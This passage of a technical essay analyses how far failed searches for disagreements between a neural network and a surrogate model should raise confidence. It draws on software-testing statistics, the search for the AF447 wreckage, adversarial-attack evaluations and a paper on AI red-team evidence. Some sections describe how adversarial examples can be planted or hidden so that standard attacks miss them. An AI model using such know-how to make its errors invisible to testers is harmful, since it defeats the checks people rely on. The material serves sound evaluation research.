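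The gap between random and chosen changes also depends on how far inputs lie from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while random changes keep a fixed chance of success. Such a classifier would be too sensitive to be useful, but random testing would easily catch a surrogate with disagreements that close to typical inputs.

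### Directed search in recurrent networks

The automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted in 2017 allow a direct comparison of random sampling with a search guided by the network's internal states. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each one. The search groups similar states to build a rough automaton from the network. It then steps through this automaton and the proposed surrogate side by side until they conflict, and runs the network on the strings involved. If the surrogate is wrong about one of them, that string is a witness. If the rough automaton is wrong, the search splits a group and starts again.

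For the parentheses task, Weiss and colleagues tested both methods on two common types of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. They gave each method 400 seconds and let the random tester try up to 1,000 strings of each length. On the GRU, the directed search reached 99.98% agreement and random sampling reached 87.12%. On the LSTM, random sampling improved to 94.19%, and the directed search again reached 99.98%. The surrogates from the directed search handled parentheses nested eight deep on both networks, while those from random sampling handled two levels on the GRU and three on the LSTM.

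On the GRU, the directed search found ten witnesses, each within 11 seconds. The random tester found two, and the second took 33 seconds. After each witness, the surrogate could handle one more level of nesting. With an alphabet of 28 symbols, a random string of six has a 1 in 482 million chance of being "((()))". One of the directed search's last witnesses was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

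The search can also stop too early. It accepts a surrogate that matches the rough automaton, but both can be wrong in the same way. All the network's states begin in a single group, so an early version of the rough automaton may happen to match a surrogate that is far too simple. Cases like the two-state automaton that the search wrongly accepted carry this risk. Weiss and colleagues reduce it by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start and by making the first split very fine. Random sampling can still show that a surrogate the search has accepted is too simple, and they suggest an even finer split when this happens.

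### Why the 3/n formula fails for a search

If a search evaluates a million inputs and finds no disagreement, we can't use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most 3 in a million. The rule requires independent draws from D, and the inputs a search evaluates are neither independent nor drawn from D.

The error can be very large. Let X be the numbers from 0 to 1, let D draw them uniformly, and set the tolerance at 0.01. Below 0.1, *f* and *g* differ by 1, so p is 10%. Above 0.1, the difference rises to 0.005 at 0.5 and then falls, always within the tolerance. A gradient search that starts at 0.3 climbs to 0.5 and stays there for the rest of its million steps. With n set to a million, the formula limits p to 3 in a million, but the true value is 100,000 in a million. The same happens for the 90% of random starts that lie above 0.1. Only the starting point was a random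 draw, so the correct n is 1, and the 95% confidence limit on p is 95%.

Independent inputs would not be enough if they came from the wrong distribution. Suppose half of the strings that occur in practice begin with the 20-bit pattern, but a version B search starts from uniformly random strings. The search will almost certainly fail, even though p is one half.

No general formula can replace the rule of three here, because the chance of missing a disagreement depends on both the shape of J and the search method. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) compares several methods for making a classifier of handwritten digits give a wrong answer. On the same network, NES succeeded in 75% of cases, the paper's own method in 95%, and two others in all of them. If the methods were tested on the same cases, each time NES failed it missed an error that existed, because two other methods succeeded in every case.

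Some searches come with a guarantee. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes a method that trains a smaller copy of a network, attacks the copy and gradually shrinks the region it searches. Under certain assumptions, the method must find an adversarial example for the original network within a fixed number of iterations. One assumption is that the attack on the copy can succeed at every iteration. If the method failed, at least one assumption would be false, but we still couldn't calculate the probability that the network has no adversarial examples.

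### Adaptive bias in software testing

Software engineers face the same problem with *fuzzers*, programs that generate many inputs to make other software fail. A simple fuzzer draws every input independently, while a *greybox* fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and builds new inputs from the most promising ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that greybox fuzzing breaks the independence assumption, because the results of earlier tests determine later tests.

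When testing has found no bugs, engineers want to know the probability that the next test will reveal one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines this probability as the *residual risk*. If the tests are independent, engineers can estimate an upper limit on it from the number of code sections that exactly one test has reached. When there are many such sections, the next test is likely to reach a section that no earlier test reached.

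This reasoning can be badly misleading for a greybox fuzzer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent tests substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop the fuzzer when it needs to run orders of magnitude longer. The fuzzer gets better at finding a particular error as it uses the results of earlier tests, so its early failures understate its later chance of success. *STADS* (2018) reports that this *adaptive bias* has a large effect at the beginning of a run and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

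Lee and Böhme propose an estimator for the chance that a greybox fuzzer's next test reaches new code, which reduces the error by up to an order of magnitude. But the estimate still describes the fuzzer's next input rather than a user's next input.

### What repeated failures do show

The restarts in a random-restart search are independent trials with the same chance of finding a witness if each draws its starting point by the same rule, runs the same number of steps with the same settings, and uses nothing learned from earlier restarts. If none of R such restarts finds a witness, the zero-failure bound limits that chance to about 3/R at 95% confidence.

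If eight restarts of 300 steps had all failed, the exact 95% upper limit on the chance that a ninth would succeed would be 31%. Counting all 2,400 steps as independent trials would give 0.125%.

The restart bound limits the chance that one more restart finds a disagreement, but not the probability that a disagreement exists. Version B of the 20-bit example has over a million disagreements, yet 1,000 restarts of the bit-by-bit search have about a 98% chance of all failing. The tester would then correctly conclude that one more restart has at most a 0.3% chance of success, since the actual chance is about 0.002%.

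The bound also applies only to further restarts of the same search. Changing the step size, the method of choosing starting points or the objective creates a new search with its own chance of success. A tester who adjusts the settings after each failure has run each search only once, and can't combine those failures into a limit for the latest search. Even with fixed settings, the limit after 1,000 failures still allows a 95% chance that another 1,000 restarts would find a witness.

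The restart bound limits p in one case, when the starting points are drawn from D and the search checks each one before moving. A restart then succeeds whenever its starting point is a disagreement, so its chance of success is at least p, and the limit of about 3/R on that chance also applies to p. But R ordinary random draws would give the same limit. With 1,000 restarts of 300 steps, the search uses about 300,000 evaluations to limit p to 0.3%, while random sampling needs only 1,000. The extra evaluations may find a witness, but if they don't, they add nothing to the limit on p.

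### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers have long debated whether to search for failures or wait for them to turn up. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call these approaches *debug testing* and *operational testing*. A debug tester picks inputs that seem most likely to make a program fail. An operational tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in use, which corresponds to D here.

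The Cleanroom method of software development largely skipped debug testing and relied on careful design followed by operational tests. Boris Beizer wrote that this led to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues add that experienced developers of software such as flight controls were deeply disturbed by the prospect of giving up debug testing.

Their paper asks which approach leaves the more reliable program after the developers have fixed every failure they found. In the simplest case, all the failures belong to one *failure region*, a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Users hit the region with probability q per input, and debug tests hit it with probability d. The program's expected failure probability after T tests is

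q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing, and q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing.

Debug testing is better if d is greater than q. With q = 0.001, d = 0.01 and 300 tests, it lowers the expected failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.00005, compared with 0.00074 for operational testing. If each debug test takes more work, the tester can run fewer of them. For small probabilities, debug testing is then better if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests. In this example, it remains better until a debug test takes about ten times as much work as an operational test.

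When a program has several failure regions, each region i adds a term qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ to the total. Debug testing is certain to do at least as well as testing under ordinary use if it is at least as likely to hit each region. Otherwise, it may find many failures that rarely affect users and miss the few that do. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because debugging seems to succeed repeatedly but does almost no good.

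In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of uses. One large region accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and five small regions account for 0.1 points each. To get the failure rate down to 1%, the developers must fix either the large region or all five small ones. They have six tests. The debug tester uses one on each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

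| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Chance of reaching the 1% target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Debug testing almost always finds a failure, but it is less likely to reach the target. Similarly, when a search keeps finding inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree, repairing the surrogate on those inputs may fix disagreements that almost never occur under D.

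The better approach can also change during testing. In another example, a program has one failure region that users hit on 0.1% of inputs and 19 that they hit on 0.01% each. Debug tests are good at finding the large region but almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the probability is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, because almost none of the small regions have been fixed. Someone repairing a surrogate could similarly benefit from starting with a search and switching to random draws when the search stops finding common disagreements.

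The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every fix removes exactly one region without creating new failures. The first assumption is safe for surrogates, because running *f* always gives the right answer. The second is as risky here as in Littlewood and Wright's calculation.

When failures are very rare, operational testing is unlikely to find any, and debug testing may be the only practical way to improve the program. Frankl and colleagues stress that debug testing still can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become. In version A of the 20-bit example, a search finds the pattern within 41 evaluations, and a single repair can reduce p from about 1 in a million to zero. But showing by random sampling, with 95% confidence, that p is now below 1 in a million still takes about three million draws without a failure.

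## How far a failed search should raise confidence

Suppose a tester has repaired every disagreement found so far, and a new search finds nothing. This should make the tester more confident that *g* matches *f*, since a search always fails when there is nothing to find. The size of the increase depends on how often the same search would fail if a disagreement did exist.

### One failed search

The *detection power* of a search, s, is the probability that it finds a witness if *f* and *g* disagree somewhere in X. If the models match, the search fails with probability 1. If they disagree, it fails with probability 1 − s. The likelihood ratio in favour of a match is therefore 1/(1 − s), and

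posterior odds of a match = prior odds × 1/(1 − s).

A prior probability π of a match becomes

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

| Prior probability of a match | After failure, s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Several weak searches can together provide strong evidence. If each of ten runs has a 20% chance of finding an existing disagreement, regardless of the other runs' results, all ten miss it with probability 0.8^10, or 0.107. Ten failures then raise confidence that there is no disagreement from 50% to 90%, almost as much as one failure at s = 0.9.

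In the 20-bit example, the bit-by-bit search always finds version A's pattern, so s is 1. On version B it succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts, so one failed attempt raises a prior of 50% to 50.0005%.

### Doubt moves to what the search misses

People who look for sunken wrecks use the same calculation. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and four searches failed to locate the wreckage. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the wreckage's possible locations by 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. The resulting map guided a new search in 2011, which found the wreckage within a week.

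In one of the failed searches, ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that the ships seem to have covered the crash site without detecting anything. If the analysts had treated that area as cleared, the later search would have skipped it.

A failed search can also raise the probability of a disagreement that the search is unlikely to find. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that *f* and *g* match, a 25% chance that they disagree as in version A, and a 25% chance that they disagree as in version B. When the bit-by-bit search fails, it rules out version A, but it would almost certainly have failed under version B too. The probability of a match therefore rises to 67%, and the probability of version B rises from 25% to 33%. Running the same search again would barely change either number.

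### Testability and the 10,000 programs

Software engineers use a related quantity called *testability*. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define it as the probability that a test rejects a program, given that the program is faulty. The definition assumes a stated distribution of test inputs and a stated *oracle*, the person or program that judges each result. If the testability is t, the prior probability that the program is fault-free is π, and the program passes T independent tests, the posterior probability is

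π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − t)ᵀ).

This is the update for a failed search with s = 1 − (1 − t)ᵀ.

Jeffrey Voas and colleagues had proposed reporting 1 − (1 − t)ᵀ as the "confidence" that a program is fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini show that this number can be much higher than the probability that the program is fault-free. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and a faulty program passes a series of tests 5% of the time. All 200 perfect programs pass, along with about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. Each program that passes has "95% confidence", but only 200 of the 690, or 29%, are fault-free.

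As with the 1,000 surrogates in the earlier example, the result depends on how common perfect programs were to begin with. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) proposed calculating the probability that a program is correct from the number of tests it had passed. This can't work as intended because the calculation makes no assumption about how likely faults were beforehand. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a program by notorious incompetents and one by the best company in the field would get the same confidence level after the same few tests.

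A probability of perfection requires a prior, but it has a practical advantage over a failure rate. A surrogate that matches exactly never disagrees, however long people use it and whatever inputs they choose. Someone who is 99% sure of an exact match can therefore be at least 99% sure of seeing no disagreement in a billion uses. The disagreement rate p would have to be about 1 in 100 billion or less to give the same assurance.

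### When high testability is a bad sign

Bertolino and Strigini found that a program with higher testability isn't always more trustworthy after passing its tests. High testability makes it more likely that a program that passes is fault-free. But if testers draw inputs from ordinary use and judge only the outputs, testability is also the rate at which a faulty program fails its users. After a program passes T tests, its expected failure rate is its testability t multiplied by the probability that it is still faulty.

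The table applies their formula to a program with a 10% prior probability of being fault-free that has passed 1,000 tests.

| Testability | Probability of being fault-free | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11% | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 23% | 0.0008 |
| 0.002 | 45% | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.000004 |

Raising testability from 0.0001 to 0.002 makes perfection four times as likely, but it also makes the expected failure rate about twelve times as high. That rate comes back down only if testability rises much further. Bertolino and Strigini prove that the expected failure rate peaks at a testability between 1/(T + 1) and 1/(πT + 1), so more tests (a larger T) or a higher prior (π) moves the peak to a lower testability.

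They advise making faults easier to detect in testing without making them more harmful in use, for instance by checking a program's internal state as well as its output. Adversarial search can do this for surrogates. In version A, a search that checks the number behind the label has a detection power of 1, although users encounter the disagreement only about once in a million inputs.

### Evidence in bits

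The same reasoning applies to *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much evidence a result can provide about whether a model's risk is elevated or acceptable. A fixed testing budget limits how far any single result could shift the odds between those two hypotheses, and Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling*. The paper measures evidence in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit doubles or halves the odds, and three bits change them by a factor of eight.

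Kaur treats each prompt in a fixed list as an independent trial. The main example has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, and the harm rate is half as high under acceptable risk as under elevated risk. Kaur's formulas give the following evidence for a clean result and for a single harmful output.

| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Clean result | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
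| 1% | 3.78 bits for acceptable risk | 2.77 bits for acceptable risk |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits for acceptable risk | 0.25 bits for elevated risk |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for acceptable risk | 0.63 bits for elevated risk |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for acceptable risk | 0.96 bits for elevated risk |

A clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. Kaur uses this to argue that safety benchmarks are more informative than some critics believe. But above about 0.27%, a single harmful output also favours acceptable risk. At 1%, an elevated-risk model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one suggests the risk is acceptable. The range in which a single harmful output counts against the model, but a clean result counts more strongly in its favour, is therefore narrow, from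 about 0.13% to 0.27%.

When a harm is rare, a clean result can raise confidence only a little, even with a huge list of prompts. With 100,000 prompts, for example, it can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur then extends the method to evaluations that adapt as they go, using two *elicitation rates*. The rate q₁ is the probability that the procedure produces harmful output if risk is elevated, and q₀ is the same probability if risk is acceptable. A failed attempt provides

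log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] bits

in favour of acceptable risk. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list when the elevated harm rate is 0.1%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits in total, because the procedure usually succeeds against acceptable models too. These rates are illustrations rather than measurements.

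A campaign in which an expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, counts as one trial. Kaur warns that counting the prompts separately is the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. The steps of a gradient search also count together as one trial.

### Existence and rarity need different evidence

For a surrogate, q₀ depends on what the tester wants to establish. If the hypothesis is that no disagreement exists, q₀ is zero, because anyone can check a proposed witness by running both models, and none will pass if the models match. One valid witness therefore outweighs any number of failed searches. The other rate, q₁, is the detection power s, so a failed search provides log₂[1/(1 − s)] bits of evidence that the models match. That is 0.3 bits for s = 0.2, 3.3 bits for s = 0.9 and 6.6 bits for s = 0.99.

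If the hypothesis is only that disagreements are rare, q₀ can be high. For example, the disagreement rate is about 1 in a million in version A and 1 in 32 in a variant where the labels differ whenever the first five bits match a pattern. The bit-by-bit search finds a witness in both, so finding one doesn't help the tester tell them apart. A hundred random draws all agree with probability 99.99% in version A but only 4% in the variant, so a sample with no disagreements multiplies the odds of version A over the variant by about 24.

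Kaur sets the amount of evidence needed by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deployment has the lower expected cost once the odds of an unsafe model have fallen to 1/L. The evidence must therefore multiply the prior odds by a factor no larger than

τ = 1/(L × O₀).

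Suppose that relying on a false match is 100 times as bad as rejecting a true one, and that the prior odds are even. Accepting the surrogate is then justified only if the probability that all the searches would miss an existing disagreement is at most 1%. This takes two independent runs at s = 0.9, or 21 at s = 0.2. If the tester initially considers a disagreement nine times as likely as a match, the limit falls to 1 in 900, which takes three runs at s = 0.9.

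### Why repetition stops helping

These run counts assume that each run has the same chance of finding the disagreement, even after earlier runs have missed it. Real searches find some disagreements more easily than others, so after a series of failures, any remaining disagreement is probably hard for the search to find.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that, if the surrogate is wrong, all its disagreements are of a kind the search can never find. Otherwise each run has a 50% chance of success. A single run then has a detection power of 0.4. The probability that k runs all miss an existing disagreement is

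0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ,

which never falls below 0.2. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, so a prior of 50% can't rise above 83%.

| Failed runs | Probability of a match | If the tester wrongly treats runs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 83.3% | 99.99998% |

The detection power of one run therefore doesn't determine how much ten failed runs should raise confidence. Ten independent failures at s = 0.2 raised the probability of a match from 50% to 90%. But s is also 0.2 for a search that always finds one disagreement in five and never finds the others. Repeating that search after one failure adds no evidence, so the probability of a match stays at 56%.

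Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove the general result in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If one run of a method misses fault i with probability m(i), two runs both miss it with probability m(i)². The average of m(i)² over all faults equals the square of the average of m(i) plus the variance of m(i). Squaring the average miss probability, which treats the runs as independent, therefore underestimates the chance that both runs miss a fault, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

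A different method can help more than another run of the same one. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two railway-signalling programs and 36 tested it, looking for eight planted faults in each program. In the second program, readers missed one fault 15% of the time and testers missed it 94% of the time, while for another fault the rates were 81% and 28%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of that program's faults undetected and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%. One round of each would leave 17.9%, even though testing was the weaker method.

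For surrogates, a second kind of search could raise the 83% limit if its blind spots differ from those of the first. If each search has a 20% blind spot and the two are independent, the chance that a disagreement lies in both is 4%, and the limit rises to 96%. If the blind spots are the same, the limit stays at 83%. Hamlet illustrates biased sampling with an urn of polished brass and steel balls. Someone draws balls using a magnet, which picks up only the steel ones, and concludes that all the balls in the urn are silver.

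Errors in the testing setup can also limit how much confidence repetition adds. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the Rabin–Miller test, which looks for evidence that a number is not prime. Each run is proven to detect a non-prime with probability at least 0.75, so 64 runs should have at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of missing one. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that after the program has spent a month in ordinary computer memory, the chance that a random memory error has made it accept every number is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. After about 21 runs, a false pass is more likely to come from such an error than from bad luck.

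A surrogate test can fail in a similar way, for example if a script accidentally compares the surrogate with itself. If there is a 1% chance of this, no number of clean runs can raise confidence that the surrogate matches the network from 50% to more than about 99%.

Gunn and colleagues also describe cases in which more agreement lowers confidence. In a police line-up, witnesses often fail to pick out a guilty suspect, so a long series of unanimous identifications suggests that the line-up was biased. But a surrogate that matches the network produces a clean result on every search, so as clean results accumulate, the tester's confidence levels off and doesn't fall.

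### Surrogates that never match exactly

Most surrogates are expected only to approximate the network. A decision tree with 16 leaves has at most 16 different outputs, so it can't reproduce a network whose output varies smoothly, and the prior probability of an exact match is zero. No number of passed tests can raise a prior of zero, as Bertolino and Strigini point out in a second paper from 1996, *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*.

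For numerical outputs, the tolerance in the definition of a disagreement solves this problem. The hypothesis is then that the outputs never differ by more than, say, 0.01, and s is the probability of finding a larger difference if one exists. The tester has to choose the tolerance before searching, because a tolerance set afterwards, just above the largest difference found, would make any search count as failed.

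Labels either match or differ, so the tester needs another kind of tolerance. The tester can ignore differences where the network's top two labels are almost tied. This keeps q₀ at zero, because a search can still prove that a larger error exists. Alternatively, the tester can accept any surrogate whose disagreement rate is below a limit, as Bertolino and Strigini do for program failure rates. Their method assigns a prior probability to each possible rate, updates these probabilities, and adds up the posterior probabilities of the acceptable rates.

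For example, suppose the disagreement rate p is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 100, and the tester will accept any rate below 1 in 10,000. After 300 random draws with no disagreement, the probability that the surrogate is acceptable rises from 50% to 95%, although the probability of an exact match is still zero. A failed search may be much weaker evidence. If the search would find a disagreement 85% of the time at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, its failure raises the probability that the surrogate is acceptable from 50% to only 60%.

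### Disputed priors

People can disagree about the prior for the same surrogate. They can start by working backwards from the conclusion, a check that Bertolino and Strigini recommend for critical software. To be 95% sure of a match after a failed search with s = 0.9, someone needs a prior of at least 66%. They can then discuss whether 66% was reasonable before the search, which is easier than discussing a bare claim of 95%.

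*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part of a prior that someone can defend. It considers every prior consistent with that part and reports the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They calculate how many miles without a death would make an assessor 95% sure that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor states only one belief, the probability that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. If that probability is 90%, 69 million miles are enough, but if it is 10%, the car needs 476 million. A standard confidence calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

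In the worst case, the car either barely meets the goal of being 100 times safer or has a rate slightly worse than the human rate. The same reasoning applies to random tests of a surrogate. Suppose an assessor gives a probability that p is at most 1 in a million, says nothing else about p, and wants to be 95% sure that p is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Prior probability that p is at most 1 in a million | Clean draws needed |
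|---|---|
| 90% | 748 |
| 50% | 2,946 |
| 10% | 5,145 |

The conservative method can require fewer draws than the 2,995 required by the zero-failure bound when the assessor has good reasons for optimism. But if the assessor holds only this belief about p, no number of draws without a failure can support a claim that p is below 1 in a million.

The least favourable prior depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for predicting that software will run without failure. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a surrogate matches exactly, has no other view about p, and sees 3,000 clean draws. Their formula gives a worst-case probability of 83% that the next 3,000 draws will also be clean. In that worst case, a surrogate that doesn't match has a p of about 0.0003, which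 is low enough to have a good chance of passing the test but high enough that a mismatch is likely in the next 3,000 draws. If the assessor instead used the worst prior for the question of whether p is below 0.001, the predicted probability of another 3,000 clean draws would be 95.5%, which is too optimistic.

These calculations still assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can greatly change conservative results.

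A conservative estimate is simpler for a single adversarial search, because the probability of a match after a failed search rises with both the prior π and the detection power s. If someone can defend only a prior of at least 30% and a detection power of at least 0.8, those values give a lower limit of 68% on the posterior probability of a match.

### Unknown detection power

Usually nobody knows s. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that there is no trustworthy way to measure the testability of highly reliable programs, because nobody has seen the faults that might remain. The Air France analysts had a similar problem, and Stone and colleagues say searchers must often rely on subjective estimates of what their sensors can detect.

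A tester who is unsure of s, the probability that a search finds an existing disagreement, can use its average for one search but not for repeated runs. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the kind of disagreement. One run then misses an existing disagreement half the time on average. If ten runs were independent with s = 0.5, their failure would raise a 50% prior that no disagreement exists to 99.9%. But if a disagreement exists, all ten runs miss it with probability 17%, almost entirely because of disagreements for which s is 0.1, so the posterior is only 85%.

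Without a defensible lower limit on the search's detection power, s, a failed search could provide almost no evidence of a match, especially if someone has used cryptography to hide a disagreement from every practical search. The tester can still report how large s would have to be to support a given level of confidence. For a single failed search to raise confidence to 95%, s must be at least 0.947 if the prior is 50%, and at least 0.994 if the prior is 10%. Testing the search on surrogates with known disagreements can help show whether those values are realistic.

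## Measuring how often a search finds disagreements that exist

A tester can estimate a search's detection power by planting disagreements and counting how many it finds, by running it on networks small enough to solve exactly, or by checking how often stronger searches later found disagreements where it had found none. All three methods rely on known disagreements, so the tester has to judge whether the results apply to undiscovered ones.

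### Planting disagreements

To plant a disagreement, the tester picks a small region where *f* and *g* agree and changes the output of *g* there. The tester then runs the search with the same settings as in the real test and checks whether it returns a witness from that region. A witness from anywhere else is a real disagreement and doesn't count as a recovery. The tester repeats this with many plants, one at a time.

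Suppose the search recovers 45 of 50 planted disagreements. The estimate of s is 90%, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. For someone who was 50% sure of a match, a search that finds no disagreement would then raise confidence to between 82% and 97%.

Demonstrating a large s takes many planted disagreements. With a prior of 50%, the earlier calculation required s to be at least 0.947, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 56 planted disagreements with no misses. With a prior of 10%, s must be at least 0.994, and showing this at the same confidence takes about 500, again with no misses.

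The confidence interval doesn't account for possible differences between planted and real disagreements. In the 20-bit example, the bit-by-bit search finds every pattern planted as in version A and almost none planted as in version B. A tester who plants 25 of each will estimate s at about 50%, but only because half the planted patterns are of each kind.

Bertolino and Strigini raise this objection to a technique that estimates testability by making small changes to single statements in a program. They accept that such changes may resemble the real faults in a short procedure. But in large, mature software, many failures come from subtler faults, such as two modules that interpret shared data differently. Faults can also mask each other, so that two together cause fewer failures than either would alone. Seeding one fault at a time never produces this masking. Changing one leaf of a decision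 tree is a similarly simple fault, and a search may find it more easily than an error that depends on several branches.

### A planted test for attacks on image classifiers

The best evidence on detection power comes from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Each one is a disagreement between the network *f* and a trivial surrogate *g* that always gives the original image's correct label. Here X is the set of allowed changes to that image.

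Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant adversarial examples to test the attacks that researchers use to evaluate defences. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Draw some random points close to the image and others at the largest allowed distance from it.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the close points from the distant ones. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
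3. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every distant point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
4. Try about as many random points as the attack used. If these succeed too, the test is too easy to show much.

The planted disagreements are introduced after the network's own earlier layers, so anything in those layers that obstructs the attack in a real search also obstructs it in the test. This makes the planted disagreements more realistic than ones created by an arbitrary change to the output.

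Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and stronger attacks broke the other two. Zimmermann and colleagues describe all 13 evaluations as weak, so the result measures how often the test detects a weak attack, not how common weak evaluations are. The test missed two of the 13, so passing it doesn't prove that an attack is strong.

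Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack could pass the planted test while ignoring the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues add a second test in which the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. A search for disagreements that mostly follows one model's gradient could similarly miss disagreements planted in the other model. Planting some disagreements in *f* and others in *g* would reveal this.

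### Plants that are too hard to find

Planted disagreements can also be harder to find than real ones. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network has no adversarial examples in a given region. They needed networks with adversarial examples that ordinary attacks would miss, so they trained each of 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points. During the same training, they repeatedly attacked the networks and trained them to resist the adversarial examples that the attacks found.

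All 260 chosen points became adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues then ran PGD (projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack) with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. These attacks found an adversarial example in only 54 of the 260 regions, or 21%.

On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points lay extremely close to correctly classified inputs. For one network, the average distance was 0.00026, although the attack could change each input value by up to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also limited how far the wrong label's score exceeded the correct label's at these points, because a larger gap made the points easier to find.

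An s of 21% would be too pessimistic for most surrogates, since nobody trained them to hide their errors from the search. A tester could plant both simple disagreements and hidden ones. If the search recovers 95% of the simple plants and 20% of the hidden ones, the conclusion depends heavily on which kind the real disagreements resemble.

### Comparing a search with exact answers

On a small enough network, a *complete* verifier can determine whether an adversarial example exists near each image. A tester can then run an attack on the same images and count how often it misses one that exists. Nobody planted these examples, so this test avoids the objection to artificial faults.

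*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) makes this comparison for classifiers of handwritten digits. The table covers four networks with the same design, each trained to resist changes of a different size. An attacker may change each pixel by up to the stated amount, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The counts are calculated from the paper's error rates on 10,000 test images and leave out images that the network misclassified before any change.

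| Allowed change per pixel | Images with an adversarial example | Found by PGD | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 57% |

At the largest setting, PGD missed 976 vulnerable images. It usually succeeded when a small change was enough to fool the network, but its success rate fell sharply when the smallest effective change was close to the limit. Tjeng and colleagues explain that a gradient attack succeeds only from starting points that lead uphill to an adversarial example, and that there are probably fewer such points when all the adversarial examples are near the edge of the allowed region. They point out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie near the limit. Zhou and colleagues placed their planted points at 98% or more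 of the allowed distance.

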